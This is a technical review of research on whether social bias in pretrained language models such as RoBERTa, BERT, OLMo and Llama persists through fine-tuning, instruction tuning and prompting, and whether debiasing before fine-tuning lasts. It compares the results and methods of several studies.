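Bias in a pretrained model can correlate with bias after fine-tuning without causing it. Suppose Wikipedia and a collection of online biographies both describe surgeons mostly as men. A model pretrained on Wikipedia and fine-tuned on the biographies will associate surgeons with men at both stages, even if fine-tuning erases everything it learned about surgeons in pretraining. When pretrained bias does cause bias after fine-tuning, a correction to the pretrained model can still fail to last, because the model may learn the same association again from the task data.

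Steed and colleagues coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that a pretrained model's stereotypes carry over into its behaviour after fine-tuning, where they cause new harms. A weaker version holds that the pretrained model determines most of the harm on a task. Even this version is demanding, because it would be false if pretraining accounted for a third of the bias on a task, although debiasing the pretrained model could still be worthwhile in that case.

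### Debiasing one classifier to help the next

Debiasing during fine-tuning takes work that each developer has to repeat, such as listing sensitive words or finding out which dialect a text is in. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether one developer could do this work for others. Their procedure, upstream bias mitigation, has three steps:

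1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on one dataset with an extra objective that discourages bias.
2. Keep the encoder and replace the final classification layer with a new one.
3. Fine-tune the whole model on a second dataset with no correction.

They tried two extra objectives, neither of which changes the training text. Explanation regularization penalises a classifier for relying on certain words. If φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction for text x when the word w is deleted, then

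loss = task loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where the sum runs over the listed words in the text and α sets the strength of the penalty. If deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" lowers the hate score from 0.7 to 0.2, φ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25α. The other objective is adversarial training to hide an attribute such as dialect or gender. Adversarial training produced useless classifiers when Jin and colleagues applied it to identity terms, so they used explanation regularization there.

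One experiment trained a model on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and then on posts from the social network Gab. The template gap in the table is calculated by applying the FPED formula to template sentences like those of Dixon and colleagues. The last column shows accuracy on harmless sentences from the New York Times that mention a group. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

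| Training | F1 on Gab | Template gap | Accuracy on news sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab only | 49.6 ± 1.0 | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 72.1 ± 7.3 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 47.8 ± 2.1 | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 66.7 ± 10.6 |
| Stormfront with correction, then Gab | 49.9 ± 1.0 | 12.2 ± 3.3 | 75.3 ± 4.8 |
| Gab with correction | 43.4 ± 1.8 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 81.2 ± 11 |

The gap fell by 7.8 points in total, but about three quarters of this came from training on Stormfront first, without any correction. The correction accounts for the last 1.8 points, which is less than the spread between runs, so this experiment doesn't establish that the correction lasted through later training. Treating the bias directly on Gab was much more effective, but it lowered F1 by six points.

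Park and colleagues trained first on a larger, less biased set of tweets. Their gain may be similar, since it also came from extra training data rather than a debiasing objective.

The evidence that a reduction in bias lasts is stronger when both stages use the same kind of text. Jin and colleagues split the Gab posts in half and used one half for each stage. The template gap was 17.7 ± 2.1 after transfer without correction and 10.0 ± 1.1 with it, a difference well outside the spread. Dialect bias also fell when they transferred a model from one collection of tweets to another. The final classifier flagged 21.0% of a set of tweets in African American English after transfer without correction and 18.8% after transfer with adversarial training. The researchers counted all of these flags as errors because they assumed that every tweet in the set was harmless. Applying adversarial training directly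 to the second collection didn't help.

The method failed on coreference resolution. Jin and colleagues used an adversary to hide gender while RoBERTa learned to predict occupations from biographies, then fine-tuned the model for coreference. On WinoBias, the difference in F1 between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it was 8.0 points for a model trained only on coreference. The difference was 10.5 points for a model that first learned occupations without the adversary, and 9.3 points for one that learned them with it. Learning occupations first increased the bias, and the adversary removed only about half of the increase.

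Combining corrections for several biases in one model was even less reliable. An upstream model trained on Stormfront and tweets, with an adversary for dialect, had a template gap of 21.3 on Gab, compared with 12.4 for a model trained on the same two datasets without correction.

### Why some corrections might last

One way to try to protect a correction is to freeze the encoder, so that later training changes only the new classification layer. In the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, freezing reduced the template gap from 12.2 to 7.8 but lowered F1 from 49.9 to 45.4. From Gab to Stormfront, it increased the gap from 6.9 to 8.2 and lowered F1 from 56.4 to 47.3. For dialect, it raised the share of tweets wrongly flagged from 18.8% to 35.2%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder can't adapt to the new task, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading clues.

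They also looked at the gradients of the task loss and the penalty, which measure how a small change in the weights would affect each one. At the end of the first stage, the two gradients roughly cancel out. If both are large, using the word "Muslim" as a clue would still reduce the task loss and only the penalty prevents it, so the bias is likely to return once the next developer drops the penalty. If both are small because the model has learned to do the task without the clue, the task loss pushes the model only weakly towards using it again in later training.

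Jin and colleagues found that the debiased models were closer to the second case. Identity terms had less influence on the models' predictions, and the gradient of that influence stayed small throughout the later fine-tuning. This fits the explanation, but the researchers only observed the gradients and didn't vary them to test whether smaller ones make a correction last longer.

### Changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning

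Steed and colleagues tested causation more directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from Bias in Bios and toxicity from Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments. Some of their interventions changed the model before fine-tuning:

- They replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones, which removes the effects of pretraining.
- They added random noise to the model's word embeddings.
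- They applied SentenceDebias at different strengths, up to 50 times the usual one. They also reversed it to add bias.

Others changed the fine-tuning data. They balanced the biographies by pronoun within each occupation. For toxicity, they removed either all comments that contained identity terms or only the toxic ones.

They measured upstream bias about occupations by pronoun ranking. For identity terms, they had RoBERTa fill in a blank in sentences about each group and used a separate classifier to rate how negative the words were. The downstream measure for occupations was the true positive rate for "she" biographies divided by the rate for "he" biographies. For toxicity it was

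false positive bias = P(flagged | harmless, mentions the term) / P(flagged | harmless)

This follows the paper's description in words. The printed formula conditions on toxic comments, which appears to be a misprint.

Changing the model had little effect on occupation bias. With random weights or noise, the pattern of bias across occupations still had a correlation of 0.93 with the ordinary model's. With SentenceDebias at 50 times its usual strength, the correlation was 0.96. For toxicity, the correlation after the random changes was 0.64, and the median bias fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not fall and sometimes rose. Some of the change may reflect a worse classifier, since the model without pretraining classified only 67.4% of comments correctly, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one.

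Upstream and downstream bias still correlated in the ordinary model, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. To find out why, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression. For occupations it had the form

log(true positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + controls

When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher (probably 10 percentage points, given the form of the equation), the true positive ratio was 6.5% higher. When the upstream association between an occupation and "she" was lower by as much as SentenceDebias lowered it for nurses, the ratio was 0.5% higher, a tiny effect in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts.

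Pretraining seemed to matter more for toxicity. A one-standard-deviation increase in the negativity of RoBERTa's words about a group was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate. A 10% increase in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning the group was associated with a 6.3% higher rate. Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the bias on both tasks, but the toxicity result suggests that pretraining may still make a real but smaller contribution.

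### Why balancing the data failed too

Changing the fine-tuning data mostly didn't reduce bias in pretrained RoBERTa, though it should have if those data explained most of the bias. After fine-tuning on balanced biographies, the pattern of occupation bias still correlated at 0.94 with the original pattern.

Steed and colleagues point out that the number of biographies with each pronoun is only a rough indicator of bias in a dataset. Removing some of the male surgeons' biographies doesn't change the content of the rest. If female surgeons write more about teaching, for example, the classifier may still mistake them for professors.

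The experiments on toxicity point to a second reason. After the researchers removed every comment with an identity term, the pretrained model's biases still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones. For a model without pretraining, trained on the same reduced data, the correlation was only 0.09. But when even a few comments with a term like "gay" remained, the model without pretraining learned the same biases as the pretrained one.

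The bias therefore seems to have two sources, either of which is enough to produce it. A pretrained model may already associate "gay" with abuse because of how the word is used on the web, and deleting the comments about gay people removes the harmless examples that could have corrected this. A model without pretraining can learn the association from the comments. This would explain why changing only the pretrained model did so little, even though pretraining can cause bias on the task. It also helps explain why Dixon and colleagues succeeded where Steed and colleagues failed. Dixon and colleagues were correcting an imbalance in the classifier's own training data, and they added harmless examples instead of deleting comments.

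### Reconciling the two experiments

Jin and colleagues' findings look more encouraging than Steed and colleagues', but the two teams intervened at different points. Jin and colleagues corrected a model while it was learning to detect hate speech, and penalised the same mistake they later measured. Steed and colleagues changed general associations in a model that had not yet learned any task. There is less reason to expect that weakening the link between "nurse" and "she" will affect how a classifier labels a biography.

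Steed and colleagues see the earlier results as broadly consistent with theirs, since both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. The numerical results are also closer than the papers' titles suggest, because when Jin and colleagues moved between datasets, the lasting benefit of their correction was small or uncertain in most cases.

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues found another reason corrections made before fine-tuning may not last in *How Far Can It Go?* (2023). They tested three such corrections on BERT and ALBERT: SentenceDebias, Context-debias, and pretraining with CDA, for which they used Webster and colleagues' models. Context-debias retrains a model so that its vectors for words like "nurse" are perpendicular to those for words like "she".

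To see how much gender information remained, they trained a classifier to tell the vectors of female words from those of male words, and applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without any gendered words. With the original BERT, the classifier assigned 78% of these words to the gender of the stereotype. SentenceDebias lowered this only to 76%, although the classifier's average confidence, measured as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5, fell from 0.20 to 0.02. The signal was therefore much weaker but almost as reliable, and fine-tuning can give a weak signal more weight if that helps with the task.

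The usual measures of intrinsic bias gave contradictory results for the same debiasing methods. Context-debias reduced BERT's effect size on SEAT from 1.68 to 0.26 but made the bias on pronoun ranking worse. SentenceDebias left the SEAT effect size unchanged but reduced the bias on pronoun ranking from 1.30 to 0.51.

Tokpo and colleagues object to Steed and colleagues' use of pronoun ranking with SentenceDebias. SentenceDebias edits the vectors after the model's layers have already combined the pronoun with the occupation. It can make "he" and "she" score alike without removing the stereotype from those layers, so the pretrained model may have been less debiased than it appeared. But when Tokpo and colleagues reversed the test and compared the probabilities of occupations after each pronoun, SentenceDebias still had the lowest bias. The objection also doesn't apply to the experiments with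 random weights.

### Correcting both the model and the task data

If a bias can come from either pretraining or the task data, correcting both should work better than correcting one. Tokpo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each version of the two models on original texts and on texts with swapped copies added. The table shows the gap in false positive rates between comments about women and comments about men in Jigsaw's collection of online comments.

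| Model | BERT, original comments | BERT, swapped copies added | ALBERT, original comments | ALBERT, swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier debiasing | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| CDA in pretraining | 0.114 | 0.038 | 0.115 | 0.038 |
| Context-debias | 0.128 | 0.049 | 0.122 | 0.048 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.108 | 0.045 | 0.106 | 0.031 |

Debiasing the pretrained model alone changed the gap by less than 10% in every case. Swapping the comments reduced the gap by 45% in BERT and 75% in ALBERT. Combining the two worked better than swapping alone in BERT, as one would expect if the bias has two sources, but not in ALBERT. Many of these differences are no larger than the spread between runs, typically 0.02 to 0.04.

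The effects were smaller on Bias in Bios. BERT's gap in true positive rates was 0.135 with neither correction, 0.132 with CDA in pretraining, 0.122 with swapped biographies and 0.116 with both. Tokpo and colleagues recommend using both, but each figure varied by about 0.02 or 0.03 between runs, so the evidence that the combination beats swapping alone is weak on this task.

### Prompting keeps the pattern but can change its size

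Prompting is a different case because it doesn't change the weights. Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.94 between the same model's occupation biases before and after prompting. No training took place between the two measurements, so the results provide little evidence about whether a correction would survive further training. The researchers also state that their results show correlation and not causation.

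The correlation between a model's biases before and after prompting can be high even when the biases change in size. For example, if its biases for three occupations are 40, 10 and −30 before prompting and 20, 5 and −15 afterwards, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every bias has halved.

Something similar happened with Llama 3 70B, which was much less biased when the researchers prompted it without worked examples, but still leaned most strongly towards the same stereotypes. Its average bias on WinoBias fell from 22.0% in the intrinsic test to 9.9% when prompted, while the correlation was 0.94. Falcon 40B's average fell only from 29.5% to 28.2%.

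Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Llama 3 8B's average bias was 30.6% with 100 examples whose answers fitted stereotypes and 20.6% with 100 whose answers contradicted them. The correlations with the intrinsic biases were 0.97 and 0.92, respectively.

A prompt can also reverse the correlation. Sivakumar and colleagues added a false statement that reversed the stereotype about the occupations in each question, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The correlation became −0.80 in Llama 3 70B and −0.56 in Mistral 7B, but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon 40B. A negative correlation means that the model now tends to favour the opposite stereotypes, which isn't fair either.

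The correlations were weaker for some other groups. On questions from BBQ, they were at least 0.98 for age but could be as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. The result for gender and occupations therefore may not hold for every kind of bias.

### From pretrained model to chatbot

Developers usually turn a pretrained generative model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on example answers to instructions. They often follow this with preference training, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people or other models rate highly. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction tuning. Mistral 7B's average intrinsic bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1%, and Falcon 40B's from 30.9% to 29.5%. The pattern of bias across occupations barely changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the results before and after tuning.

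Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed this process in much more detail by testing over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, bias rose fastest in about the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was acquiring basic language skills. Overall bias then stayed fairly stable for the rest of pretraining and through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, though some types of bias shifted slightly.

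They also tested whether chatbot training changes how a model represents stereotypes. They used activation patching on pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its internal vectors and its preference for the stereotyped sentence.
2. Add noise to the vector for "Italy", which weakens the preference.
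3. Keep the noise, but restore one of the recorded vectors and see how much of the preference returns.

The share that returns is

recovery = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (normal preference − preference with noise)

If the preference is 0.30 normally, 0.10 with noise and 0.25 after restoring one vector, the recovery is 0.75. Yahia and colleagues then restored vectors recorded from the pretrained model in the model trained as a chatbot, and vice versa. In three families of small models, the recovery was similar to when they restored the model's own vectors. Later training had evidently left this part of the representation largely intact.

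Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their experiments don't establish this. They observed ordinary training and tested no debiasing method, so they showed only that chatbot training doesn't remove these stereotypes by default. Training designed to remove them might still work. They also measured bias using sentence probabilities from StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. Chatbot training aims mainly to change a model's answers, which can become fairer while these probabilities stay the same.

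*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared what an earlier OLMo model wrote about 220 occupations with the model's training text. In the training text, only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The pretrained model mentioned women slightly less often than the training text did. Instruction tuning made the model mention women more, but the model continued to associate them with stereotypically female jobs. The comparison between the pretrained and tuned versions isn't perfectly controlled, because the pretrained model completed unfinished sentences and the tuned versions answered questions.

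*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) also reports that later training led models to describe people in all kinds of occupations as women more often, while the pretrained model's stereotypes persisted. For example, if the share of women rose from 10% to 30% for engineers and from 70% to 90% for nurses, women would appear more often overall, but the difference between the two jobs would stay the same. The cause of the rise is unclear. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the instruction-tuning text, which is too little to explain it.

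Later training can also introduce biases. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models favour female and Black job applicants and disadvantage applicants with disabilities, and that these effects are much weaker in pretrained models. It also cites a finding that preference training reduces explicit bias but not implicit bias. A chatbot may therefore avoid stereotypes when a question is openly about a group but still rely on them elsewhere. For BERT models, Gandhi and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning can amplify biases in the task data, so they apply their correction during fine-tuning.

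### Debiasing a generative model before fine-tuning

Evidence that stereotypes persist through later training doesn't show that a correction would also persist. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found that its debiasing method could be transferred between variants of a model, and takes this to confirm that bias becomes entrenched in pretraining and lasts through fine-tuning. That fits Yahia and colleagues' results, but transferring a correction between variants doesn't test whether it would last if the corrected model were trained further.

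Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, ran the more direct test. They started with three models that had already had instruction tuning: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. They first trained each on questions like "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. If p_s is the probability of the stereotyped answer and p_a that of the other answer, the loss for each question was

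loss = λ₁ log p_s − λ₂ log p_a + λ₃ (p_s − p_a)² + λ₄ KL

The first two terms make the stereotyped answer less likely and the other answer more likely. The third keeps the two probabilities close together. Without it, the correction could overshoot, as it did in a version that lowered Gemma's probability for the stereotyped answer from 81% to zero. The KL term keeps the model's predictions on neutral prompts close to the original ones. The λs set the weight of each term.

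With all four terms, Llama's gap between the two answers on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.560 to 0.059. Preference training on the same kind of pairs reduced the gap only to 0.510. It did little here even when aimed at the stereotype, although other settings might have worked better.

The researchers then fine-tuned the debiased models to predict employment, income or credit risk from short descriptions of people. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Across three models, three datasets and three measures of fairness, the debiased model was fairer than the original in 23 of 27 comparisons, though most of the improvements were small. On the income task, Llama's departure from equalized odds fell by 7%, from 0.300 to 0.280, whereas the gap on the original questions had fallen by about 90%. On the small credit dataset, the same measure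 rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

Arzaghi and colleagues also combined their method with CDA on the task examples. The table shows how far the results depart from equalized odds on the employment task, and lower numbers are better. In the frozen versions, the language model only supplied vectors to a simple classifier.

| Model | No correction | Debiased model | CDA on task data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
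| Llama, frozen | 0.268 | 0.258 | 0.262 | 0.167 |
| Gemma, frozen | 0.264 | 0.248 | 0.257 | 0.190 |
| Phi, frozen | 0.287 | 0.261 | 0.281 | 0.181 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.275 | 0.265 | 0.275 | 0.255 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.258 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.244 |
| Phi, fine-tuned | 0.318 | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.280 |

With frozen models, each correction alone did little to reduce the disparity, but together they reduced it by 28% to 38%, as one would expect if the model and the task data could each introduce the bias. With fine-tuning, which lets the model itself adapt to the task, the combined reduction was only 5% to 12%. Combining the corrections gave no consistent benefit on the other two datasets, even with frozen models.

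Fine-tuning for a narrow prediction task is also much less extensive than the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Arzaghi and colleagues applied their correction after instruction tuning, so their experiment doesn't show whether a correction made in pretraining would last through instruction tuning.
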